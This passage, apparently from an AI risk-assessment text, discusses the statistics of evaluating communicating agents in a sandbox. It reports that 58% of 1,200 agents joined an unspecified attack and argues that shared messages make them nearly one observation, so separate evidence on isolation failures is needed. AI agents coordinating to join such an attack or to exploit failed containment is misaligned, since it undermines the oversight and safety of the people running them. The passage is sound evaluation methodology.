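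Agents that can communicate are also not independent trials. Treating the 1,200 agents as independent would give a 58% chance that an agent joins such an attack, with a margin of only about 3 percentage points either way. But the agents shared messages and files, so they are closer to one observation than to 1,200, and the next group might all join or all refrain. More tests inside a working sandbox cannot reduce this uncertainty. An assessor needs separate evidence about how often the isolation fails and what the agents do after it fails.
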